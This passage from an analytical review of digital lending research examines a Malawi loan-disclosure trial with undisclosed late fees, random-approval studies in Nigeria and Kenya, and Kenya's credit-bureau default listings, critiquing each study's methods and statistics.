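| In default | 19.7% | +1.6 points | 0.015 | 0.065 |

In a group of 6,625, an extra 1.6 percentage points is about 106 more people in default. Loans in the lesson group were, if anything, slightly safer, because the share on which borrowers repaid nothing fell by about a point. The group had more people in default because its members borrowed more. If a borrower has a 15 percent chance of failing to repay each loan in full, and the chances are independent, she has a 48 percent chance of defaulting at least once in four loans. Similarly, in the group that received nothing, the number of people in default was about half the number who had borrowed.

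None of the effects on borrowing and default is large, and none is statistically significant at the 0.05 level after the correction. The lesson group was already 1.9 points more likely to have borrowed in July 2019, before the lesson began. The researchers adjust for that, and in the first three months afterwards the gap was 3.3 points, so the lesson probably had some effect on borrowing. The evidence that it increased default is weaker, because default also rose by 0.8 points in the group with the 3-minute call, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

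The warning about costs led people to borrow more, although Brailovskaya and colleagues had expected the opposite. They had modeled the lesson on an American experiment in which information about the cost of payday loans led people to borrow less.

The researchers think the most likely reason is that Malawians had assumed Kutchova cost more than it did. Of the people who completed the lesson, 65 percent said the loans were cheaper than they had thought, and only 10 percent said they were more expensive. In their VoxEU column, the researchers add that all credit is expensive in Malawi. Loans from village savings groups cost about 21 percent for two months, and moneylenders charge about 36 percent. People may also avoid loans when they are unsure of the terms, and the lesson may have removed that uncertainty.

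But the lesson also gave them the wrong late fee. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because most customers didn't know there was a late fee, and people who had borrowed before reacted no differently from people who hadn't. Those are reasonable points, but anyone who first heard of the late fee in the lesson was also told it was small, and no group in the trial heard the true figure. The trial therefore can't show how people would respond to an accurate price, which is what a regulator considering disclosure rules would most want to know.

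The story may have worked as an advertisement. Mary takes the loan, repays it on time with her sister's money, and ends with full shelves and a thriving shop. The 3-minute call had no effect on borrowing, so mentioning Kutchova wasn't enough to change it, but that call didn't describe anyone who borrowed and prospered. A fifth group could usefully have heard a lesson in which Mary's sister doesn't provide the money.

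When the researchers learned of the 12.5 percent fee, they reported the error to their ethics board. Customers in both groups that had been given the wrong figure received text messages correcting it.

Changing the product may work better than explaining it. In an experiment with an online lender in Mexico, borrowers who had to wait longer for their money were more likely to repay (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2025, *Too Fast, Too Furious?*). A delay would have a drawback in Malawi, though, since 72 percent of Kutchova borrowers said they liked the product because the money came immediately.

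### When the best customer pays late

A lender's score normally ranks people by how much the lender expects to earn from them. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) gives a simple version:

p = u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ)

Here p is the expected profit from lending to someone, ρ is the probability that she repays, u₊ is what the lender gains if she does, and u₋ is what it loses if she doesn't. If everyone who repays pays the same fee, ranking people by expected profit is the same as ranking them by how likely they are to repay.

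Late fees break that link, because u₊ is higher for someone who pays late. On a MWK 1,000 Kutchova loan, the lender earns MWK 100 from a customer who always pays on time and MWK 225 from one who always pays a few days late. Even if the late payer has a 10 percent chance of never paying anything, the lender can expect 0.9 × 225 − 0.1 × 1,000 = MWK 102.5 from her, slightly more than from the on-time payer. A score trained on profit would rank these two about equally, and a late payer who never defaults far above both.

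There is no evidence that Airtel chose customers this way in 2019. Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the "predicted profitability" was a prediction of repayment. The values ran from −0.91 to −0.01, which would make sense as default risks with a minus sign. But they expect future scores to take late fees into account. Airtel already scored returning customers with a different algorithm that used their repayment history, where a habit of paying late would be easiest to spot.

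The incentive is strong because, at the repayment rates above, the lender would have lost about 5 percent of what it lent if everyone who paid late had paid only the advertised 10 percent loan fee. At the highest late fee in the published terms, it would have roughly broken even. With the fees it actually charged, it took in about 5 percent more than it lent. This rough arithmetic assumes that people would have repaid in the same way at a lower fee, and it leaves out the cost of running the service and Airtel's income from airtime and transfers. But it suggests that the lending paid for itself only because of the part of the fee that the terms left out.

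A score designed for borrowers' welfare would rank people by Y₁ − Y₀, the difference a loan makes to their lives, but lenders can't calculate this from repayment records. About 24 percent of Kutchova borrowers said they had the money already and found the loan more convenient, while 48 percent said they didn't have the money and needed to take care of something. The second group probably has more to gain from a loan, though the first may well be safer to lend to.

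Measuring those gains would take a randomized trial, and a few lenders have at least approved loans at random. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) uses data from such microlenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia to examine how much extra profit lenders would make by using machine learning to pick customers. They would lose about half of that extra profit if they could choose only within each income group, which would keep the mix of poorer and richer borrowers about the same. Much of the extra profit therefore came from changing which income groups got loans.

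In Malawi the people who paid the most in late fees were younger and better educated than other customers, and they weren't the poorest. The researchers think they used the loans for convenience and paid little attention to the terms. People over 60 paid much less, mainly because they borrowed less.

Late payers are profitable for the lender, but people who borrow on impulse may not be. Customers normally took out about 1,000 Kutchova loans a week, but they took out more than 2,000 on July 23, 2019, the day of an Airtel marketing campaign, and almost 1,000 more the next day. The share of principal repaid on the July 23 loans was 10 percentage points lower than on loans from other days around that time, and the share of loans on which borrowers repaid nothing was 7 points higher, so the lender got back less than it had lent. The campaign had drawn in people who were less able or less willing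 to repay, and young customers were especially likely to respond.

The lender's and borrowers' interests align here, since a lender that studied its July results would advertise less aggressively. It's less clear that the campaign hurt the people who responded to it. Those who never repaid lost access to a small loan and kept $1.40. People who borrowed because of an advertisement and then paid the late fees had more to lose.

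### High satisfaction and a hidden charge

About 90 percent of Kutchova borrowers said they liked the product, and 12 percent said they had regretted a loan at some point. About 14 percent even gave its low interest rate as a reason for liking it. In the trial, the lesson group was no more likely to regret borrowing, even though it defaulted more.

Several things could explain why borrowers were satisfied despite the fees. Although the fees are a high percentage of the loan, the sums are small. The hidden part of the late fee on a MWK 1,000 loan is between about MWK 100 and MWK 170, or 14 to 24 cents. Other lenders cost about as much or more. A customer who doesn't know about the late fee, or who thinks of the money Airtel took from her account as the price of the loan, has no reason to feel cheated. The researchers also failed to reach 30 percent of people, who may have been less happy.

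The satisfaction figures and the fee records measure different things. Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people who could get the loan with people who couldn't, and found that Kutchova seems to have done little harm and perhaps some good. But everyone who paid late was worse off than they would have been with the same loan at the published price, including those who were glad to have borrowed. Eligible customers paid an average of $0.77 each in late fees over about ten months, or some $20,000 in total, and well over half of that was more than the published terms allowed.

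Borrowers in Malawi are still asking for clearer prices on other kinds of credit. In August 2026 an economics student wrote to the central bank about a microfinance loan of MWK 1.3 million, advertised at 3.2 percent a month, with repayments of almost MWK 4 million over four years. Nzangaya (2026) reported in *RBM pressed on hidden loan costs* that he wanted lenders to show the total cost, including every compulsory fee, before anyone signs.

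## Loans approved at random in Nigeria and Kenya

The M-Shwari and Kutchova results apply only to people near a credit score cutoff. Two other studies cover a wider group, because the lenders randomly approved some applicants whom their algorithms would have rejected. In Nigeria, approval improved applicants' mood and had no clear effect on the other outcomes measured. In Kenya, the researchers found large gains in income and employment, but they left out the borrowers who defaulted.

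### Why lenders approve people they expect to default

A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them. If it rejects everyone who scores below 600, it has no data on how they would repay, and a new scoring model trained on its records has to extrapolate from people who scored higher. If the model underestimates how likely they are to repay, the lender turns away good customers and never finds out. One solution, known as reject inference, is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would reject and see who repays. The bank behind M-Shwari ran an experiment of this kind.

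Getting this information costs the lender money in defaults, so it keeps the experiment small. Tala, the Kenyan lender, randomly approved a negligible share of the people its model turned down.

The lottery is also a randomized trial, so it can measure welfare effects. Everyone in the comparison has asked for credit, and the result covers both marginal borrowers and applicants well below the cutoff. The lender expects applicants below the cutoff to default most often, so they are a good group to check for harm. But the lottery provides no evidence about customers above the cutoff, who make up most of a lender's borrowers.

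### Nigeria: better mood, little other change

The Nigerian lender, which the researchers don't name, lends through a smartphone app to people with bank accounts. Loans are typically due after 28 days and cost 15 to 22 percent a month. The lender charges no late fee, but anyone who defaults can't borrow from it again.

Björkegren and colleagues ran their trial with 46,937 people who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved a random half of them regardless of score, unless the application raised a fraud warning. It approved the other half, the standard group, only if they scored above its cutoff. It also randomly set the maximum size of each approved applicant's first loan, from NGN 1,000 to NGN 13,000 (about $2.75 to $35.75). The researchers surveyed some participants by phone about three months after they installed the app and analyzed 1,618 of the responses.

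*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), the final version, has the same main findings as the 2022 draft but a more neutral title. The 2022 abstract described a gain from approval "irrespective of credit score", while the 2025 abstract limits the gain to applicants whom the lender would otherwise have denied. The 2025 wording is more accurate because approval could change little for people who already qualified.

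The table uses the 2022 draft's figures for applicants below the cutoff. SD means standard deviation. The ranges come from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of automatic approval | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took a loan from any source | +37 points | +27 to +47 |
| Total borrowed from this lender | +NGN 11,657 (about $30) | +8,135 to +15,179 |
| Borrowing from friends, family, moneylenders and airtime credit | −0.33 SD | −0.51 to −0.14 |
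| Subjective well-being | +0.28 SD | +0.07 to +0.49 |
| Coping with recent shocks | +0.01 SD | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Ability to cope with a future emergency | −0.07 SD | −0.26 to +0.12 |
| Women's economic empowerment | −0.09 SD | −0.24 to +0.06 |
| Household spending in the past week | about 0 | roughly −39% to +65% |

The well-being index gives equal weight to a question about life satisfaction and the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question screening test for depression. Most of the gain came from the PHQ-9. A rise of 0.28 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the standard group to its 61st percentile.

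That is a large effect for a small loan. Björkegren and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which cash transfers improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. Those transfers averaged $956 after adjusting for local prices, and recipients didn't have to repay them. Loan approval increased borrowing by $86, also adjusted for local prices.

The researchers suggest several explanations. Cash transfers arrive on a program's schedule, whereas these applicants had asked for money when they wanted it. They commonly used loans for everyday needs, business, medical bills and rent. Approval led them to borrow less from friends and family, which may have spared them some embarrassment. They may also have felt more secure knowing they could borrow again.

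The estimate may also be too high. Judging from the standard errors, only about 300 of the 1,618 people analyzed had scored below the cutoff, so this result, like the one for M-Shwari, may be statistically significant only because it is an overestimate. If the whole gain went to the 37 in every 100 who borrowed only because of automatic approval, their average gain would be about 0.76 standard deviations (0.28 ÷ 0.37), which is hard to believe. Timing could matter too, because people still owed 46 percent of the credit they had received when the researchers called, and some were probably feeling the relief of the money before the strain of repaying it. Across a broader set of studies, Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* found only modest improvements in subjective well-being for the average consumer.

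Offering people larger loans made no clear difference to their well-being. The estimated effect was 0.007 standard deviations for each extra NGN 1,000 in the first offer, or about 0.08 from the smallest offer to the largest, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The 2025 abstract's statement that larger loans have no effect is therefore a little too strong. Still, being able to borrow at all seems to have improved well-being more than being offered a larger loan did.

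Björkegren and colleagues also say that they can rule out large effects on income and spending, resilience, and women's empowerment. That is reasonable for resilience and empowerment, but not for spending, because the interval includes a fall of more than a third. Applicants reported their income only in broad brackets, the first from zero to NGN 9,999 a month and the second up to NGN 49,999, so an extra few thousand naira would usually leave someone in the same bracket.

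Two of the other null results are also difficult to interpret:

- The index of coping with shocks has seven parts, and one of them counts taking out a loan as a failure to cope. Automatic approval could thus lower the score while helping people keep up their spending. The researchers also tried the measure from the M-Shwari study, which isn't affected by this, and again found almost no effect. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as M-Shwari's.
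- Three-quarters of the sample were men, so the data on women's empowerment mostly show what men reported about their wives and partners.

About 7 percent of loans ended in default, but 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once. The researchers could link answers from a phone survey to the lender's loan records. Only 9 percent of people in the survey said they had defaulted, so a researcher using only the survey would have missed more than half of the defaulters.

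About 86 percent of borrowers called the loan terms fair, and 94 percent didn't regret borrowing. But a table in the draft's appendix gives a figure of 68 percent for a row labeled "Better off without partner FSP" (the lender). If the label is correct, about two-thirds of the people surveyed thought they would be better off if the lender didn't exist. That fits badly with the other answers, so the label may be reversed. The researchers don't discuss the mismatch.

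The researchers also looked for signs of a debt trap. American payday borrowers often underestimate how much they will borrow in future, but the Nigerian applicants overestimated it. On average they put their chance of trying to borrow again within 30 days at 62 percent, and only 42 percent borrowed. Some of the others may have tried and failed, since the lender rejected more than a third of the applications from people in the sample.

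### The 3 percent who answered

The 1,618 people analyzed were 3.4 percent of those in the trial. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* for the trial had called for about 4,000 interviews. The researchers lost people at every step:

| Step | Approved automatically | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 22,978 | 23,959 |
| Invited by text message | 22,602 | 23,659 |
| Agreed to take part | 2,079 | 2,471 |
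| Completed the survey | 922 | 1,135 |
| Had a credit score, so counted in the analysis | 634 | 984 |
| Share of those assigned | 2.8% | 4.1% |

People who reply to a text message and talk for 25 minutes in exchange for airtime may not be typical, which limits how far the result applies.

The difference in attrition between the two groups is more worrying. Björkegren and colleagues describe attrition as slightly higher among the automatically approved, but members of the standard group were about one and a half times as likely to end up in the analysis. Much of the gap arose at the last step, when the researchers dropped people who had no credit score, usually because they had never opened the app. Among people who had completed the survey, this removed 31 percent of the automatically approved and 13 percent of the standard group. An engineering error may partly explain this, because it delayed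 the assignment of some people to the standard group until later in sign-up, when the least interested may already have dropped out.

The researchers weighted the responses so that the two groups matched on when people had signed up. They also found the groups similar in age, schooling and household size. But weighting by sign-up date can't correct for differences in mood. Suppose a third of the standard group's respondents were of a kind missing from the other group. If they were about 0.4 standard deviations unhappier than the rest, they would account for half of the measured gain. If they were the unhappiest third of the group, removing them would raise its average by about half a standard deviation and turn the gain into a loss. There is no evidence of an imbalance that extreme, but the smaller one is plausible.

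The draft doesn't compare default rates between respondents and everyone else, although the lender knew who had repaid, even among people who ignored the text message. This comparison would have shown whether defaulters were less likely to answer.

J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria* concludes that slightly loosening credit limits can substantially improve mental health. The trial provides some evidence for that over three months, among young, mostly male smartphone owners. So few people were below the cutoff that the trial could easily have missed severe harm to a small minority.

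### Kenya: outcomes from the phone

The Kenyan study, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2025), avoids the survey problem by measuring borrowers' lives without a survey, mainly from data on their phones. The paper refers to its source only as "the Lender", but Tala has confirmed that the data are its own. Tala ran the random approvals itself, using a random number generator, and didn't tell borrowers that their approval was part of an experiment. The researchers received anonymized records afterwards.

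According to the 2024 manuscript by Chen and colleagues, the average loan to randomly approved borrowers was KES 3,675 (about $36) for 27 days, at 15 percent interest. When people apply, they let Tala read their phones. The researchers used what it collected to construct several measures:

- **Money:** the average sum mentioned in incoming text messages, and the average M-PESA balance, which M-PESA reports by text after each transaction.
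- **Mobility:** how many cell towers the phone had passed and how many cities its owner had visited in the previous 30 days.
- **Networks:** the number of text messages and contacts on the phone, and the share of contacts who had repaid Tala on time.

They added the monthly income and employment status that people had entered on the loan application form.

Because Tala collected these data on the day someone applied, the researchers could measure change only for people who applied at least twice, including 23,946 randomly approved borrowers. They tried to pair each of these borrowers with someone Tala had rejected within 30 days of the borrower's first random approval. The two people's credit scores had to be within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The rejected person also had to apply again within 30 days of the borrower's last application, without having received a Tala loan in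 between. The researchers found matches for 5,023 borrowers. On average, borrowers last applied 158 days after their first random approval and took 4.5 loans in that time.

They then estimated a difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (approved later − approved earlier) − (rejected later − rejected earlier)

Between the two applications, the share of people with work rose by about 15.1 percentage points among approved borrowers and fell by 8.4 points among rejected applicants. The estimated effect on employment is therefore 15.1 − (−8.4) = 23.5 points. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having more schooling, but it works only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the loans.

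The middle column below gives the main results, all statistically significant. The last column gives the results of a separate check, which used data that Tala's app collected monthly.

| Outcome | People who applied again | Monthly app data |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum in money messages | +14.9% | +24.1% |
| Average M-PESA balance | +8.2% | +4.4% |
| Cell towers passed | +63.6% | +39.1% |
| Cities visited | +9.4% | +4.6% |
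| Text messages on the phone | +26.8% | not measured |
| Phone contacts | +2.9% | not measured |
| Share of contacts who repaid Tala on time | +5.6% | not measured |
| Monthly income | +20.8% | not measured |
| Employed or self-employed | +23.5 points | not measured |

The income and employment results are too large to take at face value. The average person in the sample earned KES 28,490 a month, so a 20.8 percent rise is about KES 5,900. Earning that from a loan of KES 3,675 would require a return of about 160 percent a month, before interest. Some traders who are short of stock might manage this, but it isn't believable as an average. The employment effect is just as surprising. The loans would have raised employment by more than half, from 42 percent of the sample, within about five months.

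Loan applicants also reported their income and job status to the lender, and experienced borrowers may have learned which answers look good. People had less reason to exaggerate in the Nigerian survey, which found no detectable change in income, because their answers didn't affect a loan.

### What phone data can measure

Chen and colleagues had good reasons to try phone data. Surveys are expensive, and people forget things or don't always answer truthfully, while phones record what people do every day. Earlier research had shown that phone records can distinguish richer people from poorer ones. But a measure that identifies poor people may not detect when they become less poor. For example, wealthier people tend to have more phone contacts, but adding contacts doesn't make anyone wealthier.

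*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) tested whether phone records could measure the effects of cash payments. A program in Togo sent poor people five monthly payments of about $14, with the start date decided at random. A phone survey found small gains in food security (0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (0.07). The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict people's welfare from their phone records. The models predicted poverty about as well as earlier ones had, but they were much worse at predicting food security and mental health, which the payments had improved. In the published version (2025), impact estimates from the phone data alone were generally not significant. They resembled the survey results only when the researchers added survey answers collected after the payments.

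Phone data didn't show a real gain in Togo, and they could also show a false one if borrowing itself changes what is on the phone. Chen and colleagues removed Tala's own messages and any message from the 24 hours after a loan application, so the loan's arrival shouldn't count. But M-PESA also sends a text when someone makes a payment, and a borrower repaying Tala weeks later would receive one. If a phone held 100 money messages averaging KES 1,346, the sample's mean, adding four repayments of KES 4,226 each, the average loan plus interest, would raise that average by about 8 percent. That is more than half of the reported 14.9 percent increase, and it would come from repaying debt rather than from being richer.

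### The missing defaulters

The biggest problem is that the main sample excludes borrowers who defaulted, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It contains only people who applied again, and Tala doesn't let people reapply until they have repaid in full. Defaulters are the people a loan is most likely to have hurt, and until April 2020 Tala also reported them to credit bureaus.

Suppose that of 100 randomly approved borrowers, 80 repay and each gain 1 unit of welfare, while 20 default and each lose 5. The gains total 80 and the losses 100, so the loans reduce welfare by an average of 0.2 units per borrower. The 20 defaulters can't apply again, so researchers who look only at repeat applicants see the other 80 and calculate an average gain of 1.

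More generally, if a share d of borrowers default and lose L each, and the rest gain G each, the true average is (1 − d)G − dL, but the study would report G. The true average is negative when L exceeds (1 − d)/d times G. That threshold is four times the gain if a fifth of borrowers default, and 19 times the gain if 5 percent do.

Borrowers defaulted on 5 percent of Tala's loans overall. The rate was probably higher among people its model had rejected, but the manuscript doesn't report it. Even at 5 percent per loan, someone who takes four loans has a 19 percent chance of defaulting at least once, if the chances are independent.

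Leaving out defaulters would bias the results even if the loans had no effect. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* notes that many borrowers default because of temporary shocks they can't control. Suppose a study has 100 approved and 100 rejected applicants, all with jobs, and 20 people in each group lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to credit. The 20 in the approved group default and drop out of the study, while the 20 in the rejected group have no loan to default on and can apply again. If everyone who can apply again does, measured employment is 100 percent in the approved group and 80 percent in the rejected group, so a loan with no effect would appear to raise employment by 20 percentage points.

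The rejected group also has a selection problem. Rejected applicants who then found a job or another lender had less reason to try Tala again, so those who came back were probably still short of money. The researchers also dropped anyone who had received a Tala loan in the meantime, which would remove those whose circumstances had improved enough to qualify. Both would make the rejected group look worse and may explain the 8.4-point fall in its employment, although Chen and colleagues suggest that lack of credit was the cause.

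The lottery made the groups comparable at the start, but the rule about applying again undid that. The resulting selection depends on what happened to people after the lottery, so neither matching on credit scores and dates nor the difference-in-differences corrects for it.

### How far the app data help

Chen and colleagues tried to address this problem by using the monthly app data. Tala collected messages and locations from anyone who kept the app installed, whether or not they applied again, so this sample can include defaulters. Of 42,186 randomly approved borrowers, the researchers matched 10,155 to rejected applicants. They compared data from around the time of the first loan with the last data available within the following year, 235 days later on average. They still found gains on all four measures.

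This is useful evidence that the main results don't come entirely from people choosing to apply again. It also gives some idea of how many people the main sample missed. Only 23,946 randomly approved borrowers applied for a second loan during the study, so at least 18,240 of the 42,186, or 43 percent, never did. Some had defaulted, and others may not have wanted another loan.

Three of the four gains were smaller in the app data, two of them by about half, as one would expect if the main sample was missing people who had done badly. The fourth, in the average sum in money messages, was larger, but that is the measure that repayments could inflate. The app didn't collect income or employment, so this check covers none of the most striking results.

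Data on defaulters could still be missing. Borrowers who want to avoid a lender have a reason to delete its app, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have done so. The researchers used the last data available, so if a borrower defaulted and deleted the app in the second month, they would have had only her early data, possibly from before the worst of her trouble. M-PESA balances were available for fewer than half of the observations, and even complete phone data can't show whether someone skipped meals to repay.

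A more convincing test would compare everyone Tala approved at random with everyone who lost the same lottery, whether or not they applied again. A phone survey of both groups, like the one that reached 42 percent of the people called in Togo, could have measured income without a loan application. Tala knows who defaulted, so the researchers could also have reported results for defaulters separately.

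The same selection affects the finding that people who borrowed more gained more, which Chen and colleagues believe eases worries about overborrowing. Income rose by about 30 percent among the heavier borrowers and 11 percent among the lighter ones. But Tala bases loan sizes partly on repayment history, and only people who repay can keep borrowing, so the heavier borrowers were largely people for whom things had gone well. In Nigeria, where the lender randomly varied the size of the first offer, larger loans had no significant effect on any welfare measure.

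In Tala's announcement, *The Power of Data*, High (2025) wrote that the research "proves our approach is delivering meaningful change", but did not mention the missing defaulters. Zawya reported that Even-Tov, presenting the work in Nairobi, warned that data from one lender might not apply to others. Tala had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

Jung Koo Kang, another of the researchers, suggested that lenders' cutoffmay be too conservative in emerging markets, according to *Digital loans push up borrowers' social economic capital* (Amadala, 2025). That may be right, but a lower cutoff would bring in more people who default, the people the study has the least information about.

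## Default listing in Kenya

Unlike Airtel in Malawi, lenders in Kenya report defaulters to credit bureaus. They have filed millions of default listings, many over sums that would barely cover a day's bus fares in Nairobi. If those listings kept people from getting bank loans and jobs, the harm could have outweighed the benefits of the digital loans.

### How a few shillings became a record

Kenya set up credit bureaus so that lenders could check how applicants had handled earlier loans. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022), the system opened in July 2010 with commercial banks as its only members, and they shared only negative information, meaning loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. A bureau file could therefore only hurt an applicant's chances of getting a loan.

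A 2013 reform let microfinance banks join the credit bureau system and added records of loans in good standing. It also allowed bureaus to collect data from other companies, such as utilities and insurers, if the central bank approved. Lending apps joined as approved third parties. They were supposed to report both good and bad loans, but most third parties reported only the bad ones, as Gwer, Juma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Kenya's credit market landscape*.

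Until 2020 there was no minimum size for a listing, and small debts reached the bureaus. Some borrowers repaid the loan but forgot the fee, which on an M-Shwari loan of KES 1,000 was KES 75. Banks also reported charges on closed accounts and fees for processing ATM cards, according to Business Daily's *Pain of Kenyans blacklisted for amounts as small as Sh100*. Digital loans that led to a negative listing in 2019 averaged KES 5,375 when issued, but borrowers owed KES 200 or less on 42 percent of all listed loans to individuals. This suggests that many of these small debts were the remains of larger loans.

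A listing did so much damage because banks mostly checked only whether an applicant had any negative record, even though the bureaus also calculated credit scores, which at TransUnion ran from 1 to 999. An applicant with a negative record had to pay off the debt and then buy a clearance certificate for KES 2,000 before the bank would consider a loan. Clearing a debt of KES 75 therefore cost KES 2,075. Some employers had also begun asking job applicants for certificates.

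Lenders that check only whether a person is listed treat very different people alike. More than 100,000 of the people listed for small amounts were also repaying larger debts such as car loans and mortgages, according to Business Daily. TransUnion's acting chief executive said a lender using credit scores might still have accepted them.

### Counting listings and counting people

That article, written soon after Kenya capped interest rates in September 2016, gives the best-known figure. Among 600,000 cases, TransUnion found 316,455 people listed for less than KES 100 linked to mobile money. More than 400,000 people were listed for mobile loans of less than KES 200.

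For later years, Gwer and colleagues used records from Creditinfo, another of Kenya's three credit bureaus. The shares of new loans below are calculated from their totals.

| Year | New negative listings of individuals | As a share of new loans to individuals | Listed loans with KES 200 or less owing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,204,591 | 5.9% | 42% |
| 2020 | 1,427,203 | 3.4% | 44% |
| 2021 | 955,303 | 1.4% | 33% |
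| 2022 | 1,136,649 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 2023 | 933,551 | 1.5% | 20% |

It isn't clear whether the second column counts people or loans. Gwer and colleagues call these figures "borrowers" in one table and use almost identical ones as "listings" in another. If the 2019 figure counts people, 29 percent of the 7.6 million people who borrowed that year got a new negative record. If it counts loans, the share of people is smaller, because the average borrower takes about five digital loans a year and someone who defaults on three of them is counted three times.

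Adding up the bureaus' figures would make matters worse. Regulated lenders must report to all three, so one unpaid loan can appear three times.

The number of new listings in a year can also fall while the number of bad accounts on file rises. Creditinfo had 2.9 million accounts in default in the first quarter of 2020 and 1.6 million in the second, when the central bank ordered bureaus to remove small debts. By the last quarter of 2023 it had 6.9 million, even though new listings that year were less than half the 2019 level. Files stay at the bureau for up to five years, and Kenyans were taking out many more loans. A newspaper could use the same bureau's data to report accurately that listings had halved or that accounts in default had nearly doubled since early 2019.

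### The April 2020 rules

By 2020 the central bank had heard a long list of complaints. The public saw the system as a blacklist, young people had to pay for a certificate to apply for a first job, and app lenders were using the threat of listing to harass people who fell behind. New regulations took effect that April (on April 8, according to the central bank, or April 17, according to Kenya Law's *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020)). They made two main changes to default listing:

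- **A minimum debt.** Lenders could no longer report a bad loan of less than KES 1,000, and bureaus had to remove people whose only listings were below that amount.
- **Fewer lenders.** On April 14 the central bank withdrew the approvals of unregulated digital lenders and other credit-only companies, so they could no longer report anyone.

The second change applied to Tala, Branch and Okash but not to banks' digital loans, such as KCB M-Pesa and Timiza, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's unregulated digital lenders must go it alone*. The central bank withdrew 491 approvals, but the number of companies affected is often overstated. The figure in NorvanReports' *624 digital loan firms barred from sharing client data with CRBs* is the whole fall in approved third parties, from 2,618 to 1,994.

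The regulations also made a person's first clearance certificate free. A lender must give a person 30 days' notice before listing them, though the loan contract can shorten this period, according to the law firm Oraro's *Analyse This*.

The pandemic makes it hard to judge the effect of these rules. The central bank also suspended listing for loans that went bad between April and September 2020. The usual timetable then returned, with notice after 60 days in arrears and listing 30 days later, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Expiry of the Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information* (2020). A second suspension covered loans under KES 5 million that went bad between October 2021 and September 2022. It also kept a year of earlier reports on such loans out of people's credit files, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information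 for Borrowers* (2021). For 18 of the 30 months after March 2020, most borrowers who fell behind faced no new listing, whatever they owed and whoever had lent to them. The fall in listings in the table therefore can't be attributed to the KES 1,000 minimum alone.

### Did app lenders cut their lending by half?

The lenders said the lockout hurt borrowers too. Their association's chairman, Kevin Mutiso, said members had been lending KES 2 billion to 4 billion a month to four to six million people. By late 2021 they were lending KES 1 billion to 2 billion a month to 1.5 to 2 million people, according to *Digital lenders cut credit to Kenyans after CBK directive* (Alushula, 2021). Mutiso said lending fell because lenders could no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones, so they kept only their best customers, and because some borrowers who could have paid chose to default.

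Both effects are plausible, but the numbers come from a lobby group that was warning against the second suspension. The lockout also began as the pandemic was cutting incomes, which would have made lenders more cautious anyway. It is therefore unclear how much of the 50% fall over those 20 months was due to the rule.

Digital lending as a whole didn't shrink. Creditinfo recorded 39.8 million digital loans from banks in 2020 and 66.2 million in 2021, and their value rose from KES 265 billion to KES 309 billion. The app lenders' business was worth at most KES 48 billion a year, even at its claimed peak. Gwer and colleagues think the lockout may have pushed borrowers toward the banks, which could still use the bureaus. People who lost access to an app and couldn't get a bank loan may still have suffered, or they may have been better off without the debt, but nobody seems to have followed them.

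### The 83 percent ratio on the smallest loans

The Central Bank of Kenya's *Financial Sector Stability Report* (2025) puts the non-performing share of digital lenders' outstanding lending, the part borrowers have stopped repaying, at 83.1 percent for loans of under KES 1,000. Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* dates the figure to June 2025 and concludes that eight in ten of these borrowers failed to repay.

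Since lenders can't list anyone for so small a loan, it is tempting to blame the 2020 minimum. But the ratio says little about how many borrowers default. A good 30-day loan leaves the lender's books within a month, while a bad one stays until the lender writes it off. Suppose a lender makes KES 1 million of 30-day loans every month and borrowers never repay a share d of them. At any time it has KES 1 million in current loans, plus d × KES 1 million for each of the T months whose bad loans are still on its books. Counting a loan as bad as soon as it is overdue, the ratio is:

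ratio = dT ÷ (1 + dT)

If borrowers fail to repay 10 percent of each month's lending and the lender keeps a year of bad loans on its books, the ratio is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 55 percent. After 49 months it reaches 83 percent, even though borrowers have repaid 90 percent of the money lent. If they fail to repay 35 percent, it reaches 83 percent in 14 months. A ratio of 83.1 percent could therefore reflect quite different default rates, and at the same default rate, lenders that were slower to write off loans would have higher ratios.

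Small loans would have a high ratio even without a change in the rules. Limits rise with repayment, so good borrowers move out of the lowest band, leaving mostly customers who are untested or have already missed payments.

The next band up is a better check on the rule, because lenders can list people who default on loans of KES 1,000 to 5,000. Those loans still had a ratio of 69.4 percent, so the threat of listing evidently didn't keep it low. The ratio was 14 points higher in the lowest band, which could reflect the missing threat, the larger share of new customers, or both. The ratio falls as loans get larger, reaching 16.4 percent for loans of KES 50,001 to 100,000, as would be expected if lenders offer larger loans to proven customers.

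The 2025 ratios also have no earlier equivalent to compare them with. The central bank didn't regulate these lenders in 2020, and the 2025 ratios cover only digital lenders licensed since then, not M-Shwari or the other bank products. The apps that lost access to the bureaus in 2020 had to start reporting again once they had a license, so the lockout no longer applied to them by 2025. The pandemic is also unlikely to have raised the ratios directly. Both suspensions had ended more than two years earlier, so they could have raised the ratios only through old loans that lenders had never written off.

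The published ratios also aren't quite consistent. The central bank puts the ratio for all digital lenders at 15.9 percent in March 2025, below the figure for the best-performing band. An average can't be lower than its lowest part, so the figures must differ in date or method. Until the central bank explains the discrepancy, the 83.1 percent figure is weak evidence even about the smallest loans.

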